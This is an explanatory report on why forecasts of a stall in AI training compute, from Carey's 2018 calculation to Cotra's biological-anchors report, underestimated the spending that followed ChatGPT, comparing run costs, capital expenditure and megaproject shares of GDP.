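# Why forecasts of stalling AI compute underestimated investment after ChatGPT

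## What did the stall forecasts claim, and what did they get wrong?

Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts predicted that the computing power behind the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models would soon stop growing at its recent pace, because the cost would exceed what any company or government would pay. That pace did end, but within four years of OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, spending on AI had far exceeded what most of these *stall forecasts* allowed for. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the hyperscalers (the few companies that run the largest cloud data centers) were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on AI in 2026.

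### Compute, training and inference

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. During training, computers repeatedly pass examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the numbers slightly. A *training run* is the single computation that produces a model; the forecasters often called it an "experiment". *Inference* is running the finished model to answer users. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used in training or inference, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication.

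Researchers often measure large training runs in a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day. It is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^20 FLOP. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a stall forecast from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that a standard laptop would need about a year to perform that many. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

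People paid for runs of that size because larger runs had kept producing better models. Image recognition researchers noticed this first, in the early 2010s, and the pattern held as researchers turned to games and then to language. Lohn and Musser point out that GPT-3 learned to write passable program code, though nobody had set out to teach it that. Researchers also fitted curves, called scaling laws, that relate a model's performance to its number of parameters (adjustable numbers) and amount of training data. Increasing either requires more compute. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) even treated compute as a measurable stand-in for progress in the field.

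The link was never strict. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design GPT-3 is based on, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days of compute, which was very little even for 2017.

### The 2012–2018 compute trend

That last figure comes from an appendix to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the blog post that started the debate. OpenAI estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems. Where it could, it counted the operations in the model's design and multiplied by the number of training examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, and assumed that the chips did useful work about a third of the time. OpenAI hoped the estimates would be right within a factor of two or three.

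The series begins with AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained for five to six days on two graphics cards, which comes to roughly 0.006 petaflop/s-days. It ends with AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is a 300,000-fold increase in about five years, so being off by a factor of two or three at either end hardly matters. On the best-fitting line, compute doubled every 3.4 months. Under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power about every two years, it would have grown sevenfold over the same period.

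Better chips therefore explain only a small part of the growth. OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), the first stall forecast to respond to the post, assumed that the price of a unit of computation falls tenfold every 4 to 12 years, or by a factor of 1.2 to 1.8 each year. At that rate, if compute grows about tenfold a year, the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of roughly 5.6 to 8.3 a year. Carey thought AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, so after three more years on the trend, the largest run would have cost between $1.8 billion and $5.7 billion.

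Computing power per dollar then improved even more slowly than Carey had assumed. Lohn and Musser found that Nvidia's leading chip of 2020 offered only 5 percent more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor, excluding gains from lower-precision arithmetic.

### The three steps of a stall forecast

Carey spelled out the reasoning that later stall forecasts shared. First, the cost of the largest run grows at a known rate from a known starting point. Second, there is some most that anyone would pay for one run, the *spending ceiling*. Third, the date at which cost hits the ceiling follows by arithmetic:

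years left = log(ceiling ÷ present cost) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of cost)

If the present cost is $10 million and grows sevenfold a year, it will reach a ceiling of $10 billion in a little over three and a half years. If the ceiling is actually $100 billion, the trend can last 4.7 years, so a tenfold error in the forecaster's ceiling shifts the end date by 14 months.

The date when the trend must end depends only on the logarithm of the spending ceiling, so almost any ceiling yields an early end. This makes the argument strong but a poor guide to spending, because a forecaster who cares about the date has little reason to get the ceiling right. Lohn and Musser showed that the date is similarly insensitive to chip prices. They calculated that, at constant prices, a training run on the trend line would cost more than the gross domestic product of the United States by June 2026. If the compute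 a dollar buys doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027.

By contrast, a small change in the assumed growth rate changes the forecast a lot. Carey had given the trend 3.5 to 10 more years. In 2022 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, repeated his calculation with a doubling time of six months instead of 3.5 months. It found that the fast growth could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how quickly hardware improved.

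OpenAI itself accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. This was partly because companies already owned many inference chips that they could use for training.

### Four quantities that go by the name of AI spending

These forecasts put a ceiling only on the cost of a single training run, and much of the confusion about them comes from comparing that ceiling with other kinds of figures. A hypothetical company illustrates the difference.

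The company buys a cluster of AI machines for $1 billion, which is the *acquisition cost*. It trains a model on the cluster for three months. Such machines lose a little over a quarter of their value in a year as better ones come out, so three months use up about 8 percent, and the *run cost* is about $80 million plus electricity. The company uses the cluster for trial runs and inference for the rest of the year, and rents more machines from a cloud provider for $420 million. Its *yearly compute budget* is that rent plus the roughly $280 million of value its own cluster loses over the year, or about $700 million. Nineteen other companies have each bought a cluster of the same size, so *industry capital expenditure*, the total all twenty spend on long-lived assets, is $20 billion.

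So $80 million, $1 billion, $700 million and $20 billion are all correct figures for what AI cost that year, and the largest is 250 times the smallest. They also overlap, because the company pays rent out of its compute budget, while the machines it rents are counted in the cloud provider's capital expenditure, perhaps in an earlier year.

Real gaps are as wide as those in the example, which takes its depreciation rate from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). They estimated that the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost $40 million, while the hardware used for it cost $800 million to acquire. They also estimated that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, including trial runs and failures.

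The yearly compute budget has since grown much larger than the cost of any one training run. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Yet most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, its chief science officer wrote (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Even if a few took more, most of a budget this size must be going to things other than final training runs, especially inference.

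Industry capital expenditure is a broader measure still. Part of the hyperscalers' $700 billion goes to leases and power contracts, as Axios noted, and much of the capacity serves customers other than the best-known AI developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

Carey's ceiling for a private company was $20 billion for one run. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front, but that is the cost of acquiring the whole facility. Using it for a few months costs a small fraction of that, so the $38 billion figure doesn't show that the industry has broken through Carey's ceiling.

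### The end of a growth rate and the level of spending

With the quantities sorted out, the stall forecasts come apart into two claims that deserve separate verdicts.

One claim was that training compute would stop doubling every 3.4 months. It did, and sooner than the forecasters' arithmetic required. In *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) counted less than one doubling in the largest runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the three years before. But Lohn and Musser wrote in January 2022 that the trend had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. That fits poorly with their own numbers, which put the trend line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day of GPT-3's release, more than five times what the model had used. Sevilla and colleagues used a larger set of models and found a doubling time of about ten months for the largest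 systems since late 2015. They suspected that both the 3.4-month figure and Lyzhov's near-standstill were partly due to small samples.

Growth later picked up again but did not return to the old rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, compared with every 3.4 months under the earlier trend. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 3,000 times as much as AlphaGo Zero. If the 2012–2018 trend had continued between the two models, the increase would have been about 170 million times.

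The forecasters were right that the trend would end, but the mechanism they described had little to do with it. When the trend broke, around 2018, the largest run cost about $10 million. Carey's ceiling for a private company was two thousand times higher. He had said that his figures were upper bounds and that the trend might halt sooner, so the early end doesn't refute anything he wrote. But no developer had come close to spending the most it could, so the end of the trend is poor evidence that the ceilings were accurate.

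The other claim was about how much money would be invested, and it was more often an assumption than a stated prediction. Lohn and Musser, among others, assumed a ceiling on spending, and with it who would pay and from which budget. None of these forecasters said that spending would stay low, and Lohn and Musser expressly expected the compute used in future models to keep growing. Carey's ceiling of $20 billion was roughly what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. In 2026 OpenAI, a much smaller company than either, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026). Both figures are annual budgets, so they can be fairly compared, and the assumption was much too low.

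Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a single training run, by contrast, grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023, far below the 5.6-fold or more needed to continue the old trend. As of July 2026, Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's estimates, which cover only some models, put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. Carey's $20 billion limit on spending for one run still holds. The money he and others did not foresee went mostly into things other than the run itself.

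A forecaster could thus be right that the doubling would end and still misjudge how much money would be invested and where it would come from. The rest of this report covers why research budgets looked like the natural source, why hardly anyone counted on large revenue from consumers, and why the cloud companies' willingness to fund construction with their own cash, and then with debt, came as a surprise.

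## Why did forecasters take research budgets as the limit?

The largest training runs of 2018 were research projects whose results nobody sold, so a company's research budget looked like the natural source of the money. In his July 2018 calculation, Carey supposed that the largest experiment outside government would cost $20 billion, because Amazon and Google each had a research and development budget of about $20 billion a year. This was a poor estimate of what companies could spend, but it caused little error in the date he was calculating.

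### Carey's calculation

Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months for compute, which is a tenfold rise in a little under a year. He concluded that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 years if the price of computation kept falling at its recent pace of tenfold every 12 years. If the price returned to its long-run pace of falling tenfold every 4 years, the cost would rise tenfold every 1.4 years.

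Carey used AlphaGo Zero's cost as his starting cost and estimated it in two ways. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million and that other projects used it too. Carey put AlphaGo Zero's share, with electricity and other costs, at $10 million to $30 million. He also calculated that renting the same Google chips at the public rate would have cost an outside customer $35 million. Google's internal cost was probably a tenth of that, or about $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million with the preliminary experiments. The two ranges meet at $10 million, so he used that figure.

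The rest is the usual arithmetic of a stall forecast, here in powers of ten:

years left = years per tenfold rise × log10(ceiling ÷ starting cost)

The ceiling of $20 billion is 2,000 times the starting cost of $10 million, and the base-10 logarithm of 2,000 is 3.3. Multiplying this by the unrounded growth figures, 1.129 and 1.391 years per tenfold increase, gives 3.7 and 4.6 years. Private companies would therefore have had to leave the trend between spring 2022 and early 2023, counting from July 2018. The starting cost is a rough estimate, but an error in it would barely change these dates. If AlphaGo Zero had cost $3 million, companies would have reached the limit only seven to nine months later.

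Carey's calculation contains a small error. The yearly growth in cost is the yearly growth in compute minus the yearly fall in prices, all measured in powers of ten. Compute on the trend grows by 1.03 powers of ten a year, but Carey used 0.97, which is the number of years compute takes to grow tenfold. With the correct number, cost rises tenfold every 1.05 to 1.28 years, which leaves private companies 3.5 to 4.2 years. This differs from Carey's estimate by less than five months.

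His figures were upper bounds. One reason he gave for an earlier halt was that AI research might prove less economically useful than expected. His widest range, 3.5 to 10 years, reaches 10 only if the United States government spends up to 1 percent of gross domestic product on a run and specialized chips make computation a thousand times cheaper than the normal trend would.

Carey considered that AI might pay for itself, but only in an extreme case. He wrote that for the trend to last much more than a decade, the economy would have to grow tenfold or more every year. He thought the most likely cause of such growth would be some extremely powerful AI, whose gains would also justify the investment. He left out the case in which AI earns enough, or is expected to earn enough, for companies to multiply their spending while the economy grows at an ordinary pace. His ceiling on private spending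 stayed at $20 billion however much a training run might bring in.

### Research budgets as a fixed sum

*On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 forum post that took up Carey's limit, gave the clearest argument for treating the research budget as a real constraint. If large companies keep their research budgets roughly constant, more money for AI has to displace other research, and the managers of that research will resist. The trend might therefore stop well before a training run cost as much as the whole budget.

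The post acknowledged in a footnote that the argument fails if companies keep raising their total research budgets, as Amazon and Google were then doing. Google's budget rose by 19 percent in 2017, and the Amazon figure that Carey used rose by 41 percent. Even growth at that pace would not have sustained the trend, because each doubling of the ceiling adds only four or five months at Carey's rates, while the budgets took two to four years to double.

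Another footnote in the post directly compares the cost of a run with the research budget. If the trend had held, the largest project of late 2019 would have cost about $700 million, or $2 billion to $3 billion if the company couldn't spread the cost of the hardware over other projects. The author thought this feasible for Google, which by then had a research budget of more than $20 billion. But the higher estimate is mostly the price of hardware, and companies don't pay for hardware out of a research budget in the way the comparison implies.

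### Pesenti's much lower limit

People who ran AI research inside the companies could be far more pessimistic than Carey. Jérôme Pesenti, then Facebook's vice president for AI, told a conference in July 2019 that the growing need for compute was keeping him up at night (VentureBeat, 2019). He thought companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most they could afford for one experiment. He expected researchers' use of compute to keep growing, but more slowly, because growth of ten times a year was "just not possible".

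According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP*, the Facebook vice president told Wired that a top experiment might cost seven figures at the time, but that it would not reach "nine or 10 figures" because "nobody can afford that". He added that in many ways the field had already hit the wall.

That puts the ceiling below $100 million, less than a two-hundredth of Carey's. Taken literally, the claim was wrong when Pesenti made it. Google's parent company, Alphabet (2018), reported interest income of $400 million for the last three months of 2017, enough for four experiments at $100 million each. Pesenti probably meant only what the head of a research lab could justify asking for. In the same interview, he spoke of weighing costs against benefits and of getting the most out of the compute his lab already had. A lab that earns nothing directly has to compete with every other use of the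 company's money, so a limit of tens of millions of dollars is plausible for such a lab.

Pesenti was right about the growth rate of costs but underestimated the level they would reach. The most expensive run on Poleg's chart cost nine figures, and none has reached ten. GPT-4 had already cost nine figures in 2023 if one counts the purchase of the hardware, as a finance department would.

Both men asked what a research organization would pay for an experiment, not how a large company pays for computers. Pesenti answered as someone running a lab, while Carey took the whole research budget as a generous maximum.

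### Research expense and capital expenditure

Research is one of the expenses on a company's profit statement. In its annual report, Alphabet (2017) lists the main parts of this expense as pay and offices for research staff, depreciation, and other equipment costs. Alphabet's research expense rose by $2.7 billion in 2017, to $16.6 billion. Pay and offices accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase, and depreciation and equipment for $0.6 billion. Because the total included engineers' pay, Google could not have spent all of it on a training run and still paid them.

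Amazon's figure of $22.6 billion is even further from a budget for experiments. It comes from an expense line called "technology and content". Amazon's *2018 Annual Report* says this line includes research pay, but also the upkeep of the company's online stores and the servers, rent and electricity behind Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. AWS had operating expenses of $13.1 billion in 2017, according to Amazon (2018), and the company books most of them on this line. So a large part of what Carey took for a research budget was the cost of running cloud data centers.

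Under American accounting rules, a company records chips and buildings bought for research as assets if it can use them for something else later, and as an immediate research expense if it can't. AI chips usually have other uses, since the company can use the same chips to train another model or serve customers.

Suppose a company spends $20 billion, the whole of Carey's ceiling, on AI machines and writes them off evenly over four years. At purchase, its cash falls by $20 billion, the equipment on its books rises by the same amount, and its research expense doesn't change. Each year afterwards, the company charges $5 billion against profit as depreciation. If researchers use the machines for a quarter of the time and paying customers use them for the rest, only $1.25 billion a year counts as research expense. That would have raised Google's 2017 research expense by less than 8 percent.

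The cash for such a purchase can come from the year's operations, from reserves, from borrowing or from selling new shares. These are the relevant figures from the two companies' filings for 2017, beside the research lines that Carey used:

| 2017, in billions of dollars | Alphabet | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Research line in the profit statement | 16.6 | 22.6 |
| Operating cash flow | 37.1 | 18.4 |
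| Capital expenditure paid in cash | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| Cash and securities at year-end | 101.9 | 31.0 |
| Long-term debt at year-end | 4.0 | 24.7 |

Operating cash flow is what remains after a company has paid its staff, including researchers. Alphabet's was $37.1 billion in 2017. It spent $13.2 billion of that on property and equipment, leaving $23.9 billion of free cash flow, and used $4.8 billion to buy back its own shares. It had $102 billion in reserve, very little debt, and an unused $4 billion credit line. Some of the reserve was harder to access because foreign subsidiaries held $62.8 billion of it, and a new American tax law had just imposed a one-time charge of $10.2 billion on foreign earnings. Even so, the reserve and one year's operating cash flow came to $139 billion, seven times Carey's ceiling.

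Amazon had much less cash to spare. In 2017, besides its cash purchases, it acquired $9.6 billion of equipment through capital leases, under which a company gets the use of a machine now and pays for it over several years. If Amazon had paid cash for that equipment, its free cash flow for the year would have been about minus $1.5 billion. But it could borrow, and in August 2017 it issued $16 billion of notes, partly to pay for the grocery chain Whole Foods Market. It spent $14 billion in cash on acquisitions and other investments that year. Both sums were close to Carey's limit for the private sector, and neither had to come out of a research budget. A year later Amazon's operating cash flow had risen by two-thirds, to $30.7 billion.

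If Carey had used 2017 capital expenditure as his ceiling instead of research spending, though, he would still have arrived at $20 billion or somewhat less. Alphabet's capital expenditure that year was lower than its research expense. Amazon's cash capital expenditure was less than half of its technology and content expense, and about equal to it if leased equipment and buildings count.

Treating any one year's budget as the most a company would ever spend misled him more. Capital expenditure can rise as far as cash and credit allow if managers expect a return. According to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), the combined capital expenditure of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft went from $31 billion to a planned $650 billion in a decade. Nothing in the 2017 filings pointed to an increase of that size, but they did show that at least one company could spend several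 times its research budget once it had a reason to.

### The calculation with a larger ceiling

One can test how much the low ceiling distorted Carey's result by putting other sums into his formula while keeping his starting cost and growth rates. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives a total of $777 billion for the hyperscalers in 2026. Axios gave a lower total of $650 billion, but that covered only four companies and was based on the plans they had announced by early February. Vanguard's total is far too high to be a realistic ceiling, because using it assumes that several competing companies would put everything they spend on long-lived assets into a single training run.

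| Ceiling for one run | Years left | End of the trend, from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Carey's research budget) | 3.7–4.6 | Spring 2022 to early 2023 |
| $139 billion (Alphabet's 2017 reserves and operating cash flow) | 4.7–5.8 | Early 2023 to spring 2024 |
| $777 billion (hyperscaler capital expenditure, 2026) | 5.5–6.8 | Early 2024 to spring 2025 |

Raising the ceiling 39-fold extends the trend by about two years. Even if Carey had known in 2018 how much money was coming, he would still have calculated that the old growth rate had to end by 2025 at the latest. He could have calculated the middle row at the time. The date there is about a year later than his own result, so his figures were not quite the upper bounds he took them for.

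The last row exaggerates the effect of the correction, because Carey's formula compares the ceiling with the cost of a training run, while $777 billion is the purchase price of assets. At Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate, a three-month run uses up about 8 percent of the machines' value. If the whole $777 billion had gone into AI machines, a three-month run on all of them would have cost about $62 billion, plus electricity. With that ceiling, the trend lasts 4.3 to 5.3 years, only seven or eight months longer than Carey allowed.

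By the same reasoning, Carey's $20 billion limit was much higher than it looks. A three-month run costing that much would need about $250 billion of hardware, which no company could have bought in 2018. Even on Carey's own assumptions, companies would have run out of cash for hardware long before they reached the limit of their research budgets, so those budgets were not the binding limit.

Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for another five years with existing hardware. Carey called this forecast bold because, by his own figures, private companies would drop out before then and the government could keep up for at most one more year.

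The larger sums of 2026 don't make Brockman's forecast correct, because the industry didn't yet have that money when his five years ran out. A training run that kept to the trend would have cost $39 billion in July 2023 if chip prices had fallen quickly and $268 billion if they had fallen slowly. Lohn and Musser's finding on Nvidia's chips makes the slow fall more likely. By Vanguard's count, the hyperscalers' capital expenditure for the whole of 2023 was $154 billion.

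## Why did forecasters compare AI with Apollo and the Manhattan Project?

In Carey's calculation, private companies stop funding training runs once the cost reaches $20 billion, and only a government could spend more. Forecasters estimated how much more by looking at *megaprojects*, very large public undertakings such as the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo program, which put people on the Moon. They usually measured the cost of these projects as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total yearly output, because the American economy is several times larger than it was in the 1940s or 1960s.

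GDP also sets a known limit on compute spending, because spending that keeps growing much faster than the economy would eventually consume all of its output. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla of Epoch AI, following Carey and others, gave this as the reason fast growth could not last many years. Megaprojects give a more useful figure, well below that limit, because they show what share of its output a society has actually been willing to spend on one purpose.

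That share is a generous ceiling for one training run, and no run has come near it. But it was too low as an estimate of how much money AI as a whole could attract.

### Lohn and Musser's milestones

Lohn and Musser based their January 2022 forecast on the rental price of Google's AI chips. At the chips' advertised top speed, one petaflop/s-day cost about $450, so training GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million. They thought $4.6 million was more realistic, since no real system runs its chips at full speed all the time, but they used the lower figure to avoid exaggerating how fast costs were rising.

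They then held the price constant and let compute double every 3.4 months. By the end of 2021, the trend line called for a run of just over one million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. They compared the cost of later runs on the line with some very expensive things:

| Yardstick | Cost | Date when a run would cost as much |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US laser fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
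| Search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, scaled to the present economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | Roughly $25 trillion | June 2026 |

The laboratory and the Higgs search took many years, the Apollo figure covers one year, and a training run lasts a few months. These differences hardly affect the dates when training costs would reach each figure, because costs on the trend line rise more than tenfold a year.

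Lohn and Musser thought that even a run as expensive as the whole Higgs search, about $13 billion, was improbable in the near term, so the trend had to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already. That conclusion didn't depend on comparisons with Apollo or GDP, and it put their practical ceiling on spending below the $20 billion Carey had allowed a private company. They also calculated that by December 2025 a model on the trend line would occupy every AI chip in every cloud data center for three years. Even if there were ten times as many chips as they estimated, that date would be only a year later.

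They also estimated that a model with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, their stand-in for GPT-4, would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. One with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they called "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". They didn't write that a company couldn't afford it, but the comparison with a state's budget was unnecessary, since Alphabet's operations had brought in $2 billion every 20 days in 2017.

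*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 240,000 petaflop/s-days, roughly half of what Lohn and Musser had supposed. At their rental price, that compute would have cost $109 million, well over twice the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated. So the rental price, which Lohn and Musser had chosen as a cautious estimate, was too high for a large developer using newer chips.

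### Cotra's path to 1 percent of GDP

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, needed a forecast of spending for every year, and not just a date when a trend would end. In her 2020 report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, she asked when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much compute this would take, largely from comparisons with the human brain, and set it against the compute that money could buy in a given year:

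affordable compute = spending on one run × FLOP per dollar

She also allowed for better algorithms, which reduce the compute required.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reasoning about spending. Cotra assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, which required the cost of the largest run to double about every six months. She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of companies such as Google.

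Cotra based her forecast for the years after 2025 on how much cash large technology companies had and how much they could borrow. Microsoft and Alphabet each had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, and Facebook and Amazon each had more than $50 billion. Such a company's market value was about ten times its cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought it might also borrow 10 to 50 percent of that value, or $100 billion to $500 billion, for a project that could produce transformative AI. She guessed that by 2040 a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the project. Salaries, data and preliminary experiments would take part of the money, so she put the final training run at $100 billion.

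Summaries of her report differ on how fast spending grows on this path. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of two years after 2025, while Hadshar lists 2.5 years as the input to Cotra's model. Cotra herself writes "about two years", but her endpoints imply 2.3 years, because growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings.

Cotra capped spending on a training run at 1 percent of the largest country's GDP, based on the cost of the megaprojects. By her figures, the Manhattan Project cost 1.7 percent of a year's GDP over five years, and Apollo cost 3.6 percent over its four peak years. She expected transformative AI to be worth more than either, so she allowed the project 1 percent of GDP a year for five years, or 5 percent in all. If the final training run takes a fifth of that budget, it can cost 1 percent of GDP. With the economy growing 3 percent a year, spending reaches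 the cap around 2042 if it doubles every two years, or around 2047 if it doubles every 2.5 years.

Cotra's cap was more than ten times Carey's limit for a private company. She also counted a company's cash and credit, which Carey had left out, so the criticism that forecasters looked only at research budgets doesn't apply to her.

Even the $1 billion run at the start of Cotra's forecast was beginning to sound "kind of absurd", the blog Astral Codex Ten remarked in February 2022, because OpenAI had been founded with $1 billion in total. The post then used the Manhattan Project to test the $100 billion that Cotra expected for 2040. At the project's height, the United States spent about 0.5 percent of its GDP on it, equivalent to about $100 billion today. This comparison made a huge cost look possible, whereas Lohn and Musser had used a megaproject to argue that a cost was out of reach. A megaproject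 can support either conclusion because it shows only what one government chose to spend, which doesn't determine what others will spend.

### A projection of compute without a forecast of spending

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla projected the past growth of training compute forward. That growth already includes the growth in spending, so they avoided the question of who would pay. To date the slowdown, they used their update of Carey's calculation, which gave 8, 12 or 18 more years of fast growth, and weighted the three cases at 75, 20 and 5 percent. The weighted average is 9.3 years, which puts the slowdown around 2031.

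In their simulations, growth slows gradually from a doubling every six months to roughly the old pace of Moore's law, a doubling about every 20 months. The date of the slowdown is when growth is about halfway through this change. At the old pace, cheaper chips would account for most of the growth, so this is in effect also the date when spending would stop rising much faster than the economy.

Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called these results "projections, not predictions" and didn't expect them to be particularly accurate. They projected that the largest training run of 2025 would use about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range up to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, more than three times the top of that range. Their method assumed almost no slowdown by 2025, so an early spending limit can't explain why the projection was too low.

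### What the shares of GDP measure

The figures for the megaprojects vary so much that a forecaster could choose almost any ceiling between 0.4 and 4 percent of GDP. Carey allowed the US government 1 percent for one run. Lohn and Musser put Apollo at 2.2 percent a year, while Berg and Ho have 0.8 percent. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, puts the Manhattan Project above Apollo, although most of the others have it well below. Most of the disagreement disappears once one knows what each of them divided by what:

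| Project | Source | Share of GDP | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | Berg and Ho | 0.4% | Peak year's cost ÷ that year's GDP |
| Manhattan | Astral Codex Ten | About 0.5% | Spending at its height ÷ GDP |
| Manhattan | Tunguz | 0.9% | Apparently the whole project's cost ÷ GDP of 1945 |
| Manhattan | Cotra | 1.7% | Five years' cost ÷ one year's GDP |
| Apollo | Tunguz | 0.7% | Cost in 1966 ÷ that year's GDP |
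| Apollo | Berg and Ho | 0.8% | All of NASA's spending at the peak ÷ GDP |
| Apollo | Cotra | 3.6% | Four peak years' cost ÷ one year's GDP |
| Apollo | Lohn and Musser | 2.2% | Probably Apollo's cost ÷ all federal spending |

Cotra's 3.6 percent for Apollo comes to 0.9 percent a year, which is close to the figures from Tunguz and from Berg and Ho.

Lohn and Musser's 2.2 percent matches Apollo's share of the federal budget in 1966, when the program cost about $3 billion and the government spent about $135 billion. It can't be a share of GDP, because NASA's entire budget, including Apollo, peaked at 0.8 percent of GDP. Using that peak share instead lowers the $450 billion in their forecast to about $164 billion, which the trend line passes in May 2024, five months earlier than they calculated.

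The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, when the United States produced about $225 billion a year, which gives Tunguz's 0.9 percent. Cotra's 1.7 percent should measure nearly the same thing but is almost twice as high. It is probably a mistake, because it would mean that the project spent close to its peak rate in all five years. The discrepancy makes little difference to her cap, since Apollo alone would support a figure near 1 percent.

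Sums in present-day dollars differ even more. Tunguz puts Apollo's 1966 spending at $59 billion, while Berg and Ho put it at $244 billion. They differ because Tunguz adjusted only for inflation, whereas Berg and Ho applied NASA's share of GDP at the time to the 2025 economy, which is about four times as large as the 1966 economy even after inflation. Berg and Ho's method is the right one for judging how large an effort a country could make again.

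### Hyperscaler spending in 2026 beside the megaprojects

Berg and Ho's figures imply a US GDP of $30.5 trillion in 2025. Growth of 5 percent, including inflation, would bring it to about $32 trillion in 2026. Vanguard's figure of $777 billion for the hyperscalers' capital expenditure would then be 2.4 percent of GDP, which is three times NASA's share at the height of Apollo and six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

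The lower total from Axios, $650 billion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, is 2 percent of GDP, or an average of 0.5 percent per company. On average, then, each company planned to spend a larger share of GDP in 2026 than the government spent on the atomic bomb in the project's most expensive year.

This comparison is fairer than most because both figures are annual spending. It still overstates the AI effort somewhat, since the companies also spend on warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing, and build some of their data centers abroad. But the share would fall below NASA's only if AI made up less than a third of Vanguard's total.

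By mid-2025, AI spending was already heading toward the scale of the Apollo program. Berg and Ho asked how much compute the US government could acquire if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on NASA, or $244 billion a year. They found that simply extrapolating Nvidia's sales to American buyers gave almost the same amount, about $230 billion a year, without any government program. A national project could still train a much larger model, mainly by pooling competing companies' chips in one organization. Berg and Ho estimated that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

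### Why companies could exceed a yardstick meant for states

Apollo and the Manhattan Project earned no money. Taxpayers paid the whole cost and Congress had to keep approving it, so the projects' share of GDP reflects how much the country was willing to spend to reach the Moon or build a weapon. Companies build data centers because they expect customers to pay to use them. They have no reason to stop at 1 percent of GDP, or any other share, as long as their managers expect the income to exceed the cost and their investors agree.

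Private construction booms would have been a better comparison, and one available to forecasters in 2018. By Tunguz's figures, railroad spending reached 6 percent of GDP in 1870, and telecommunications spending reached 1.2 percent in 2000. Investors funded much of both booms because they expected a return, though many never got one. Six percent of GDP in 2018 was about $1.2 trillion, more than the hyperscalers are spending in 2026. But raising Carey's government ceiling from 1 to 6 percent of GDP would extend the compute trend by only about a year.

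A state will also spend more than a megaproject costs when it fears for its survival. Tunguz puts American spending on the Second World War at 37.8 percent of GDP in 1944. Apollo and the Manhattan Project fall between ordinary research spending and wartime spending, and the forecasters had no strong reason to place AI at exactly that point.

AI chips also have many more uses than most of what megaprojects build. A Moon rocket is useful for little besides lifting heavy loads into space, but a company can use its chips for other work after a training run ends. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute, which leaves the rest for Google's other products and its cloud customers. If a training run fails, the company loses a few months of computing time but keeps the chips, so a large purchase is much easier to approve than if the whole sum depended on one experiment.

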